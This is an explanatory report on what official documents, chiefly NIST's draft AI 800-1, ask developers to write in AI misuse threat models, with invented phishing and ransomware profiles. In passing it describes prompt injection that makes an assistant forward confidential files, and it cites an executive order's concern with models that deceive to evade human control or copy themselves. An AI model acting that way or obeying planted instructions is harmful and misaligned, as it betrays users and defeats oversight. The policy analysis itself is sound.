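# What governments and standards bodies ask of AI misuse threat models

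## What is a misuse threat model, and which official documents ask for one?

A misuse threat model is a structured account of who might use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause harm, what steps they would take, how the model would help, and what would result. Companies that develop large AI models write threat models to decide what to test before a release and which protections to build. Since 2023, governments and standards bodies have also addressed threat models, mostly in voluntary guidance and in a few cases in law.

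The AI models at issue are general-purpose ones, such as the large language models behind chatbots, which can draft a letter, write software or explain a laboratory procedure for anyone who asks. Nobody can test such a model against every bad use, so its developer has to choose which uses to worry about, and records the choice and the reasons in a threat model. A misuse threat model covers only deliberate misuse by people. It excludes accidents, such as when a user who follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a drug dose could be harmed.

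### The four parts, and a phishing group

A misuse threat model has four parts. The first is the threat actor, a person, group or state that might deliberately use a model to cause harm. The second is the harm pathway, the chain of tasks that must succeed before the harm occurs. The third is the model's contribution, meaning which of those tasks it helps with and how much. The fourth is the harm itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards and measurement methods, asks developers for roughly these four things in its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), also known as AI 800-1. NIST calls the result a threat profile.

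Suppose a group of four criminals wants to steal from mid-sized companies by targeted phishing, that is, by emails that imitate someone the recipient trusts in order to get a password or a payment. The group has to:

1. choose companies and find the employees who handle payments;
2. collect public facts about each employee, such as a manager's name or a regular supplier;
3. write a message that fits those facts, and answer any reply;
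4. set up a false login page and get the message past the spam filter;
5. use the stolen password to read the mailbox and redirect a payment;
6. move the money through other people's bank accounts before the bank can recall it.

A language model helps a great deal with tasks 2 and 3, somewhat with the code for the login page, and hardly at all with task 6, which requires people willing to lend their bank accounts. The harm is the money the companies lose.

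Some invented numbers show why the chain matters. Working by hand, the group sends 100 tailored messages a week, one in a hundred yields a usable mailbox, and so it commits one theft a week. With the model, it sends 2,000 messages at the same success rate and gets 20 mailboxes. But its helpers can move the proceeds of only five thefts a week, so the harm rises fivefold while the number of emails rises twentyfold. A better model that doubled the success rate would give the group 40 mailboxes but still only five thefts. NIST's list of difficulties in this field includes the general point that harm to the public often requires a chain of tasks, only some of which the model helps with, and that obstacles in the physical world may matter more than anything the model can do.

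### What the parts decide

The developer can use the chain of tasks to decide which capability to test. For this group, the relevant model evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) concerns task 3. The developer could give the model public facts about consenting volunteers, have it write to them, and compare how many click the link with how many do so when humans write the messages. A developer who had written only "cybercrime" might instead have tested whether the model can find flaws in software, which is a sensible test for a different threat but would reveal nothing about these four people.

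How well a model must perform before it becomes dangerous depends on the actor. A fluent model changes what criminals who write poor English can do, but gives those who write well little more than speed. A state intelligence service that needs a particular official to open a message has staff to write it, so a model would make a difference only if it wrote better than they do. NIST similarly says that a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, and that developers should treat these as separate threat profiles.

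Uplift is the improvement in an actor's ability to carry out a task that comes from using the model. In the example, it is twentyfold for writing emails. An uplift study measures this directly by comparing people who attempt a task with the AI system's help to people who attempt it without. In *Our Research Agenda*, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, plans to compare less skilled people who have a model with others who have only the internet. The institute also runs a cheaper test, in which it gives a model requests for help with crime and grades whether the model answers substantially or refuses. This test measures willingness to help rather than uplift, because a model that answers every criminal request may still give no uplift if its answers are no better than web search results.

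Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what actors could already do with other tools, so the choice of comparison can determine the result. Suppose the group can already download a free model that lets it send 1,500 messages a week. That gives it 15 mailboxes, and its helpers are already working at their limit of five thefts a week. The new model then adds no thefts, although its uplift over writing by hand is still twentyfold. NIST limits its guidance to marginal risk. This is reasonable because refusing to release the new model would protect nobody from this group. The weakness is that if every developer compares its model with the one that came out just before, each release can look harmless while the total climbs from one theft a week to five.

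The threat model also affects the choice of safeguards, which are measures that make misuse harder. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups current practice into five categories: filtering the training data, training the model further (for instance, to refuse harmful requests), monitoring use, controlling access, and evaluating the model before release to inform the other choices. The report is about weapons and serious cyberattacks, but the first four categories are easy to apply to the phishing group.

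Filtering the training data would achieve very little, because a phishing email is mostly an ordinary business email with a false sender. Refusal training stops a criminal who asks for a phishing email by name, but not one who asks for a polite reminder from a supplier about a change of bank details. Monitoring looks better, because an account that writes 2,000 such reminders a week to strangers stands out even if each message looks ordinary. Identity checks on customers would also help, by making it harder to open a new account after the developer closes the old one. Some of the best protection lies outside the model. A company that telephones its suppliers before it changes their bank details will defeat most of these emails.

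The ranking changes with the threat. A lone actor who wants to make a biological weapon may need only a few good answers, too few for a monitoring system to notice by volume. Filtering the training data makes more sense in that case, and NIST mentions biological sequence data as something developers might remove. Monitoring fails against both threats if the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it learned in training, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines.

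### Two senses of "threat modelling"

Security engineers used the phrase "threat modelling" long before it was applied to AI misuse, and they still usually use it to mean drawing a diagram of a system, listing who might attack it, and looking for the weak points. When the system contains AI, the AI is the target. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a taxonomy that NIST put out for comment in November, sorts these attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An attacker might slip doctored examples into the training data, or hide instructions in an email so that a company's AI assistant forwards confidential files.

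In the misuse sense, the AI system is the attacker's tool. It may be working exactly as its developer built it, and the victim is a third party, such as the clerk who pays the false invoice. The developer's incentives therefore differ, because money spent anticipating misuse mainly benefits strangers, while securing its own system protects the developer and its customers.

NIST keeps the two apart in its recent work. In a draft profile on cybersecurity and AI, NIST lists securing the components of AI systems and thwarting AI-enabled attacks as separate areas, next to a third on using AI for defence. The bulletin that announces NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) likewise distinguishes cyberattacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which is simply the Trump administration's name for AI,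 as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains.)

The two senses overlap in places. A user who words a request to get around a model's refusals is attacking the system in order to misuse it. Theft of the model's weights is the more serious overlap, because the thieves can then run the model without the developer's monitoring. A misuse threat model for a capable actor may therefore have to begin with a break-in. But even a secure model can be misused by someone like the phishing group, which can pay for a subscription and does not need to break into anything.

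### The documents

Eight documents or groups of documents come up in discussions of official demands for misuse threat models, and several have changed status since publication. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The Trump administration has since issued its own order on advanced AI and security, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

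NIST released the second draft of AI 800-1 five days before the revocation and cited the order as one of its grounds for writing the draft. NIST's announcement, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, describes the contents as voluntary best practices and invites comments until 15 March 2025. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The US AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that wrote the draft, now has a new name and new tasks, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It still develops guidelines and makes voluntary agreements with developers, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

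The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, an unofficial online copy. But companies sign it to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, which are binding, and companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way.

In the table, ISO and IEC are international standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC are their European counterparts, and the G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies.

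| Document | Issuer | Date | Status in late 2026 | Legal force | Word for a threat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | US President | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | While in force, bound agencies and put reporting duties on some developers | None; "red-teaming" (adversarial testing) and assessments of misuse |
| AI 800-1 | NIST | July 2024; second draft January 2025 | Apparently still a draft | Voluntary | "Threat profile" |
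| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | European Commission, from a text by independent experts | July 2025 | In use | Voluntary, but a route to compliance with binding law | "Systemic risk scenario"; "risk modelling" |
| Research agenda and related publications | AI Security Institute | From 2023; agenda 2025 | Current | None; research | "Threat model"; "risk model" |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001; European standards for the AI Act | ISO and IEC; CEN and CENELEC | 2023; European work from 2023 | ISO/IEC standards in use; the European ones missed their 2025 deadline | Voluntary; following a European standard can create a legal presumption of compliance | "Risk source"; "reasonably foreseeable misuse" |
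| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 | October 2023 | In use, with voluntary public reports | Voluntary | None; "risks" and "misuse" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | UK and South Korean governments, with AI companies | May 2024 | Standing pledge | Voluntary | None; "severe risks" and "thresholds" |
| State laws on advanced AI | California; New York | Both signed in 2025 | California's in force since January 2026; New York's takes effect January 2027 | Binding on large developers | None; "catastrophic risk" in California |

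The terms in the last column differ in substance. "Severe risk" and "catastrophic risk" name outcomes, which a developer can assess without specifying an actor or a chain of tasks. The EU's "scenario" comes closer to a threat model because it must describe how the harm might occur. The AI Security Institute writes full threat models with the Home Office and law enforcement, but it does so for its own research and doesn't require anyone else to write them. Of these issuers, NIST most plainly asks developers for all four parts, though in a voluntary draft that it has apparently never finished. In general, the issuers whose texts describe a misuse threat model more exactly have less power to require one.

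## How did Executive Order 14110 and its agency reports describe the threats?

Executive Order 14110 was in force for nearly fifteen months but never required developers to produce a threat model. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined a dangerous kind of model, provided for reports from the companies building such models, and set deadlines for federal agencies to study the threats. Most of the threat analysis is in the agencies' studies.

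### The definition

The order called the models it considered dangerous "dual-use foundation models" and set five conditions for them. A model had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision (learning from raw material such as text without human labels), have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and be useful across a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

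The order gives three examples of such tasks. The first concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table compares the examples with the four parts of a threat model.

| Example | Actor | Tasks | Model's contribution | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | "Non-experts" | Design, synthesise, acquire or use a weapon | "Substantially lowering the barrier of entry" | Implied |
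| Cyber operations | None named | Find flaws in software, then exploit them | Automation | Attacks on a wide range of targets |
| Evasion of human control | No human actor | Deception or obfuscation | All of it | None named |

The first example comes closest to a threat model, but "non-experts" covers both a teenager with no money and a rich sect with no biologists, who would get stuck at different tasks. The four weapon tasks are also joined by "or", so a model that helped with design alone would qualify even if nobody it helped could ever produce the weapon. In a harm pathway, by contrast, every task must succeed. The definition also doesn't specify the baseline against which a barrier counts as lower. The third example is misuse only if a person uses the deception.

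The list is open-ended, since it begins with "such as". The phishing group from the previous section would still probably fall outside the definition, because five thefts a week are too few to threaten the national economy.

The order handled safeguards better. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added protections against dangerous requests, so the classification depended on the model's underlying capability. That is the right starting point when an attacker may get round the refusals, especially for models with published weights, where users can remove the refusals altogether.

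### What developers and agencies had to produce

Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from developers under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Developers were to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, companies were to report any they had carried out on four subjects:

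- help for non-state actors in developing, acquiring and using biological weapons;
- the discovery of software flaws and the writing of code to exploit them;
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- the possibility that a model could copy or spread itself.

The order required companies to report tests but not to run them, so a company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject. The interim list was also narrower than the definition, since it left out chemical and nuclear weapons and any help a model might give to a state's biological programme.

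The order used computing power to decide who had to report. The interim threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The biological threshold is a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biological model can be dangerous at a much smaller size. But such a model might have too few parameters, or too narrow a use, to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Computing power is a convenient trigger because it is easy to count, but it does not indicate who would misuse the model or how.

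The order's clearest threat model concerns cloud computing. In it, a foreign hacker rents American computers, trains a large model on them and uses it in an attack. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose safeguards for the rental step. Cloud companies would report foreign customers who trained such models, and foreign resellers would check customers' identities and keep records of their payments and internet addresses.

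The order gave assignments to several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days to report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Regulators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, had 90 days to assess the risks in their sectors, and DHS had to write guidelines for infrastructure owners. The Commerce Department had 270 days to report on models with published weights, and the Defense Department had to commission a study of AI and biology. NIST's assignment on testing and managing dual-use foundation models led to its AI 800-1 guidelines.

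### How much did AI add to the weapons threat?

DHS finished its CBRN report in April 2024 and released it in June. The order had told the department to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside evaluators. According to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024), the report's central finding was that known gaps in existing biological and chemical security rules, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether intended or not. DHS considered access to a laboratory still a hurdle, but warned that cloud laboratories, which customers operate remotely, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed.

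In *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the DHS office behind the report, told the journalist Nover that AI would lower barriers "for all actors, including malign actors", an even looser description of the actor than "non-experts". She described the pathway better, saying that physically making these weapons remains hard and that her office wanted "pathway defeat", meaning chances to stop an attacker at any stage from the first idea onwards. She was less worried after studying AI more closely.

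The recommendations follow the same approach. According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, they include keeping data on what makes pathogens dangerous out of public databases, checking the customers of high-risk tools, and appointing someone in each biological laboratory to guard the step where digital designs become physical material. DHS also wanted standard test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop could not tell what this would involve. Such thresholds are hard to define because the danger of an answer depends on who receives it.

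The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which wrote the Commerce Department's report, paid much more attention to the baseline. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) draws on 332 public comments, two public events and existing research. It counts a risk from published weights as marginal only if the risk passes three tests. These tests would apply, for example, if a company wanted to publish a model that explains a hazardous laboratory procedure.

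1. Would a closed model of the same kind, which people can use only through its developer's service, pose less risk? If both pose the same risk, it isn't marginal.
2. Does the model add risk beyond search engines, other existing technology and smaller AI models?
3. Does it add risk beyond the models that anyone can already download? NTIA considered this test most relevant to policies that would restrict publication.

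The first test suits Biden's question of whether published weights need special treatment. A developer shouldn't use it for a misuse threat model, though, because under this test a capability that was equally disastrous in open and closed models would not count as a risk. NTIA partly addresses this by adding that the existence of equally unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another one.

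NTIA stated flatly that no current model, open or closed, gave any uplift on CBRN weapons over information on the internet. I give limited weight to that statement because NTIA calls the comparison with search engines unclear elsewhere in the same discussion.

 

NTIA concluded that the evidence justified neither restricting published model weights nor ruling out future restrictions, and recommended that the government monitor the risks. It acknowledged that if the government waits for proof of danger, that proof may come only after a dangerous model has been released and can't be recalled. To partly address this, it proposed monitoring the leading closed models, because open models tend to match them within months or years.

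The study that the Defense Department commissioned, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), concerns specialised tools for biological design more than chatbots. An expert committee assessed what these tools add, which it called the capability uplift, in three applications:

- **Toxins.** Existing tools could design and redesign them, but the likely harm was local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might model some relevant features, but the data were too thin and the biology too complex for much more.
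- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee found that AI helps most with ideas and design, and doesn't necessarily make it easier to physically produce an organism. It measured capability and left the rest of the threat model to a framework the Academies published in 2018, which also considers how usable the technology is, how well the product works as a weapon, what the actors need, and what could stop them.

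Some of the apparent disagreement between these documents arises because they assessed different things. Callahan was predicting what AI would do for attackers, NTIA was describing the models of mid-2024, and the National Academies were mostly assessing a different kind of tool. All of them treated physical production as a major obstacle. The more serious disagreement is over data. DHS wanted to keep sensitive pathogen data out of public training sets. The Academies wanted the government to fund more public biological data for AI, and proposed an "if-then" strategy in which new data would trigger new tests. For example, if researchers established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, the government would check whether AI models could now predict or design virulence. Some of the data that would trigger these tests is data that DHS wanted to protect.

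NTIA's finding of no uplift has held up least well. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites more recent assessments in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to develop and acquire biological weapons. The point about the physical obstacle has held up better, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still notes that someone has to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it works.

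### Cyberattacks and infrastructure

DHS based its infrastructure guidelines on risk assessments of 16 sectors, which the responsible agencies had completed by January 2024. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* lists three kinds of risk from these assessments: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI. Only the first counts as misuse in this report. The agencies expected adversaries to use AI to expand and improve their existing cyber tactics, which at least implies a baseline of what they could do without AI.

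The guidelines are for the owners and operators of infrastructure, which limits what they can cover as a misuse threat model. A water company can train its staff and plan for incidents, but it can't control which model an attacker uses or what that model will refuse to do. A later DHS framework addresses developers and, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024), encourages them to test for vulnerabilities and to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure.

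NTIA was more specific about attackers. It thought that adapting a published model would especially help groups that attack often enough to have their own training data and somewhere to experiment. It doubted that other hackers would bother, given the free tools already online. It also suggested that, in the near term, published weights might help attackers most with phishing and similar deception. The order's example was the automated discovery of software flaws, so if NTIA was right, the order's definition overlooked what might be the most immediate cyber threat.

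### What the revocation ended, and what came after

Three days after revoking the order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, directing his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan for AI (Federal Register, 2025). The instruction to collect developers' test results lapsed, as did a less noticed plan to make some or all of the infrastructure guidelines mandatory. The agency reports remained as evidence, but the order behind them was no longer in force.

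In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it has since renamed it CAISSI. The centre still tests models for security risks. Its focus on "demonstrable risks" could usefully exclude speculation, but it fits badly with NTIA's warning that the evidence may come too late. The Academies' if-then strategy was meant to prepare for a risk before anyone could demonstrate it.

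The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 kept much of the old list of threats. It warned that the most powerful models might pose new risks in cyberattacks and in developing CBRN or explosive weapons, and asked CAISI to work with developers to evaluate the models for these risks. It also called for institutions with federal research funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, continuing a policy from Biden's order. Like that order, the plan named dangerous capabilities but did not specify who would use them or by what steps.

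Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 is narrower. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that agencies are to use a classified benchmarking process to decide which systems are "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capabilities. That test does not consider biological weapons. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. Under the White House text, developers can also ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.

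The scheme is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order had required developers of such models to report on them but set up no procedure for suspending one.

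## What does NIST's draft ask developers to write down about attackers and paths to harm?

NIST wrote AI 800-1 for developers, whereas federal agencies wrote their reports on weapons and infrastructure mainly for officials and infrastructure owners. The second draft explains how a company can work out its own list of threats. It has seven objectives: identify misuse risk, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, mitigate it, monitor for misuse, and disclose what the company does. Each objective has practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of documents that would show the developer had followed it. A developer may substitute a different practice, but NIST asks for similar documents and a reason to think the substitute works at least as well.

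The threat model is part of the draft's first objective, and developers do most of the work on it before training. They forecast what the model will be able to do (Practice 1.1), write threat profiles based on the forecast (Practice 1.2), and then estimate how likely and how serious each harm would be (Practice 1.3).

### Forecasting from proxy models

Because a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet, NIST suggests studying proxy models, which are deployed models with similar capabilities. For example, a company planning a larger successor to a model it released a year ago would find out how often people misused the old model, how useful it was for real tasks that could serve a harmful purpose, and how well its safeguards worked. NIST recommends starting with proxies that many people have used and studied, but also looking at much weaker and much stronger models. If a weaker model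 already presents some misuse risk, the developer should prioritize measuring that risk in the new model.

The company then records which proxies it used, which of their capabilities matter for misuse, and how it expects the new model to differ. It should also judge how uncertain the forecast is. If the new model might need stronger protection than planned, NIST suggests testing it more often during development and preparing more safeguards.

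This method suits a company that is catching up with others. A company building the world's most capable model has only weaker proxies and must extrapolate, and NIST concedes that the amount of data, computing power and parameters has an uncertain relationship to what a model can do. The forecast is therefore least reliable for the most capable models. The draft partly addresses this by letting experts experiment with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. But the first list of threat profiles is due before training begins, so anything the experts discover has to go into a later version.

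### The threat profile

Practice 1.2 is the core of the threat model. It covers the same four parts as the phishing example: the actors, the chain of tasks, how relevant the model's capabilities are to each task, and the harm. Judging relevance is the most demanding part for the developer, who has to go through the whole chain and say where the model helps and where it makes no difference. NIST recommends using real data, case studies or expert opinion to write the profiles and find gaps in the list.

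The developer should then have three documents: the list of profiles, a description of how it selected them and why it judged their coverage adequate, and a plan for updating the list. The description is valuable because the developer has to justify what it left out. But NIST sets no test for adequate coverage and doesn't ask the developer to document the evidence behind each profile.

The draft's glossary defines a threat profile differently, as a malicious task, the actors, the ways they could use the model for the task, and how this could cause harm. This definition leaves out the chain. For the phishing group, a developer could write that criminals ask the model for convincing emails and that victims then lose money. That would satisfy the glossary but omit the helpers who move the stolen money, even though they set the limit on the harm. A developer who wants a useful profile would do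 better to follow Practice 1.2.

Later practices depend on the profiles. The developer is supposed to list the tests it ran for each profile, compare its red team's expertise, resources and time with those of the relevant attacker, and use the profiles when judging whether someone might steal the model. If a profile describes the attackers only as "criminals", nobody can tell whether five testers working for two weeks adequately represent them.

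NIST also encourages developers to share profiles with each other and the public, except for sensitive details, to build common knowledge and save effort. For chemical and biological threats, it suggests publishing the general method and broad categories of actor, and considering a smaller audience for detailed profiles and newly discovered routes to harm. This is sensible, but outsiders who can check how a company wrote its biological profiles still can't check the profiles themselves.

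### Who might use a chemical or biological weapon

Appendix D of the draft applies the method to chemistry and biology. It first separates states from non-state actors. States often have expert scientists, large resources and specialised facilities, and may pursue strategic aims. Non-state actors usually lack some of these advantages and may have other motives. The draft gives three example profiles of non-state actors. The last column of the table is an inference from the descriptions.

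| Non-state profile | What the actor has | What the actor probably lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Organised violent group | Several members, some funding, possibly access to relevant facilities | Scientific expertise |
| Individual with advanced scientific expertise | A doctorate or similar experience in a relevant field | Helpers, money, perhaps a facility |
| Lone actor or small group | Malicious intent | Expertise and most resources |

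The developer can then assess each actor on four dimensions:

- scientific expertise and laboratory experience;
- time and operational constraints;
- the ability to get materials, including money, suppliers and facilities;
- the ability to get hold of AI models and use them well.

The last dimension matters because an attacker who can retrain a model on private data, or get around its refusals, effectively has a more dangerous model than an attacker who can only type questions into a chatbot.

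The draft next asks developers to describe the barriers each actor faces, which NIST sorts into three types. Technical barriers are scientific difficulties, such as a lack of the know-how that people acquire only by working in a laboratory. Operational barriers are logistical, such as the need for equipment, money, staff and suppliers who don't ask questions. Motivational barriers keep people from trying at all. The idea may never occur to them, the work may look too hard, or they may fear being caught.

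Different actors face different barriers. Scientific advice could help an organised group that already has money and premises. It adds less for a trained scientist, and a lone actor would still lack equipment or materials. NIST notes that an actor who overcomes the technical barriers but not the operational ones may be able to do only limited harm. It still leaves open that a model could help with operational barriers, because a model can't supply a building but might help someone manage with fewer resources.

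The motivational barriers are the most surprising part of the appendix. A model might raise the risk by making a complicated project look manageable, or by reducing the need for accomplices, who might refuse or go to the police. Testing whether the model's answers are correct would miss this effect. NIST suggests elsewhere in the appendix that uplift studies could measure changes in participants' confidence and motivation as well as their success. But volunteers in a harmless experiment are a poor guide to what would tempt a would-be attacker, so motivational barriers are probably the hardest of the three to study.

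The draft combines actors and barriers into threat scenarios and lists three broad ones: the release of a known agent that spreads from person to person, the use of a chemical or non-spreading biological agent where many people gather, and the creation or use of an enhanced or new agent. These are only starting points for more specific scenarios. NIST advises developers to work with subject experts and expects government agencies to supply some of the information about real attackers.

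The appendix leaves a lot to the developer. It suggests concentrating on how a model helps less sophisticated actors, which is reasonable, but the developer's choice of actors also determines how much it spends on security. The draft says that basic access restrictions and user checks can manage many chemical and biological risks, and that a developer may not need the strongest protection for its model weights unless its own assessment identifies sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. A company that leaves states off its list of attackers can therefore save money, and the main check on that choice is the company's own explanation of why its coverage is adequate.

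Developers also have to choose whether to write detailed profiles at all. NIST considers them necessary mainly when a model may advance the frontier of chemical and biological capabilities available to malicious actors. Other developers can usually rely on simpler methods, such as comparison with a proxy. This spares small companies a lot of unnecessary work, but it also makes the threat model depend on the capability forecast. A company that underestimates its next model may therefore skip the analysis that would have revealed the mistake.

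The appendix also departs from the chain-of-tasks approach at the end, where a table lists capabilities, such as laboratory assistance, with the benefits and risks of each. NIST acknowledges that placing capabilities along the pathways in the threat profiles may be more useful, because this shows where a safeguard would have the most effect.

### Grouping hackers and finding what to test

There are too many hackers for a developer to predict what each would do with a model, and they differ too much to treat as one actor. In Appendix E, NIST recommends grouping hackers who do similar things, using categories that cybersecurity defenders already have. These categories are based mainly on attackers' motivation and sophistication, which roughly means their expertise and resources.

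Defenders usually start by separating hackers who work for states from criminals who want money. A developer can divide these groups further by goal, such as ransom or stealing trade secrets for criminals, and spying or sabotage for state hackers. It can also divide them by whether they have their own tools or "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, or use ready-made tools. The draft also mentions sellers of hacking tools and access, politically motivated "hacktivists", and individuals who simply want to cause harm.

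The developer then looks for scenarios with serious consequences, such as the disruption of critical infrastructure. Many of these involve more attacks, or more effective ones, of a kind that already happens. NIST distinguishes three ways a model could bring this about:

- Automation lets attackers carry out more attacks with the same resources.
- Attainment raises their chance of success, for example by giving them better techniques.
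- Accessibility lets many more people carry out a given kind of attack.

The phishing group shows why the distinction is useful. Sending more messages was automation, and a higher success rate would have been attainment, but neither could raise the group's thefts above the five a week that its helpers could handle. Accessibility could raise the total, because if the model let ten other groups start phishing, each might bring its own helpers, and the eleven groups together could reach 55 thefts a week.

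Each of the three also suggests a different test. For automation, the developer can measure how much of an attacker's time the model saves. For attainment, it can compare what attackers could achieve with the model to what they achieve now, and for accessibility, it can study beginners.

NIST suggests looking for bottlenecks, the points where an attacker is currently short of time, skill or money. It also recommends studying past attacks. Several of the costliest were worms, programs that spread from computer to computer on their own, so a worm is a good candidate for a scenario. Considering which attacks would be profitable can reveal other scenarios. A skilled hacker may not bother with a small dental practice that could pay only a few hundred dollars, but thousands of such practices become attractive targets if a model does the work cheaply.

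To get from a scenario to a capability it can test, the developer can ask four questions.

1. What real tasks does the scenario involve? "Finding software flaws" is too broad, because a common flaw in a website is far easier to find than one in a well-protected operating system.
2. How would the attacker use the model? It might advise a person, work mostly by itself, or do something in between. The attacker's skill and budget matter as well.
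3. How well must the model perform?
4. What defences would it meet, such as email filters or systems that detect intruders, and how might each side adapt?

The performance an attacker needs from a model depends on whether they can keep trying. Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. If the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, and the attempts are independent, 20 tries give an 88% chance of at least one success. Against a closely watched system, the first failure may raise the alarm and prevent further tries, in which case the chance stays at 10%. A developer therefore needs to know which scenario applies before dismissing a 10% score as harmless.

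### An illustrative cyber threat profile

The draft doesn't include a completed profile, so the one below is an invented example of what a developer following Practice 1.2 and Appendix E would write for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

The developer uses its previous model as the proxy. In tests, that model could advise a skilled person on separate stages of an intrusion, but it could not keep track of networks with more than a few machines. The developer expects, with low confidence, that the new model will handle larger networks.

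The actor is a moderately sophisticated gang of six criminals who want money. They rent their ransomware and buy stolen passwords from other criminals. Only one member can find her way around an unfamiliar network. They have ordinary paid accounts with AI services and couldn't steal a model's weights. They target regional hospitals.

| Task in the chain | How the gang does it now | Relevance of the model |
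|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a hospital and estimate what it can pay | A day of reading | Moderate; saves time |
| 2. Get in | Buys a stolen password | Low |
| 3. Find and take control of the important systems | Two weeks of the expert's time | High; this is the bottleneck |
| 4. Copy records and lock the systems | Uses rented software | Low |
| 5. Negotiate the ransom | In poor English | Moderate |
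| 6. Collect and hide the money | Pays a specialist | Low |

The harm is that the hospital postpones operations and turns ambulances away while its systems are down, so some patients suffer or die. The hospital also loses money and confidential records.

If a model did most of task 3, the gang's expert would have time to attack more hospitals (automation). If it could guide a beginner through the task, gangs without an expert could also carry out these attacks (accessibility). The developer should test task 3 in an isolated, simulated hospital network with ordinary monitoring, first with unskilled people using the model and then with the model working alone. The model would need to be reliable, because one mistake could alert the hospital.

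The three documents for this profile might read as follows.

- List: ransomware against hospitals, next to separate profiles for state sabotage, phishing and the sale of access to networks.
- Selection and coverage: the developer chose hospitals because an interruption endangers patients, and it checked the list against recent attacks and with two outside specialists. It left out worms for now and explains why.
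- Updates: the developer reviews the list every six months, and sooner if police report a gang using AI for task 3 or a test shows unexpected skill at task 2.

A profile that said only "criminals may use the model for ransomware" would have allowed tests that are much easier to run, such as puzzles from hacking competitions. NIST considers those puzzles useful for comparing models but not for estimating what a model could do to real systems, which are larger and messier. The better test, simulating an entire network, may have been hard to arrange when the draft came out, since NIST observed in January 2025 that few benchmarks did this.

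The ratings in the table can be disputed. The model's relevance to task 2 is rated low only because the gang buys its passwords. If the model made break-ins cheap, the gang might stop buying passwords, and the rating would be wrong. NIST warns that attackers will adapt their methods, which is the best reason to take the update plan seriously.

### How the second draft differs from the first

NIST published the first draft in July 2024. Its treatment of threat profiles was shorter and ran in the opposite order.

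| | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work | Threat profiles, impact, capability forecast | Capability forecast, threat profiles, risk assessment |
| Contents of a profile | Capabilities of concern, actors, malicious tasks | Actors, chain of tasks, relevance of capabilities to each task, harms |
| Documents | List, selection and coverage, experts involved | List, selection and coverage, update plan |
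| Glossary entry for "threat profile" | No | Yes |
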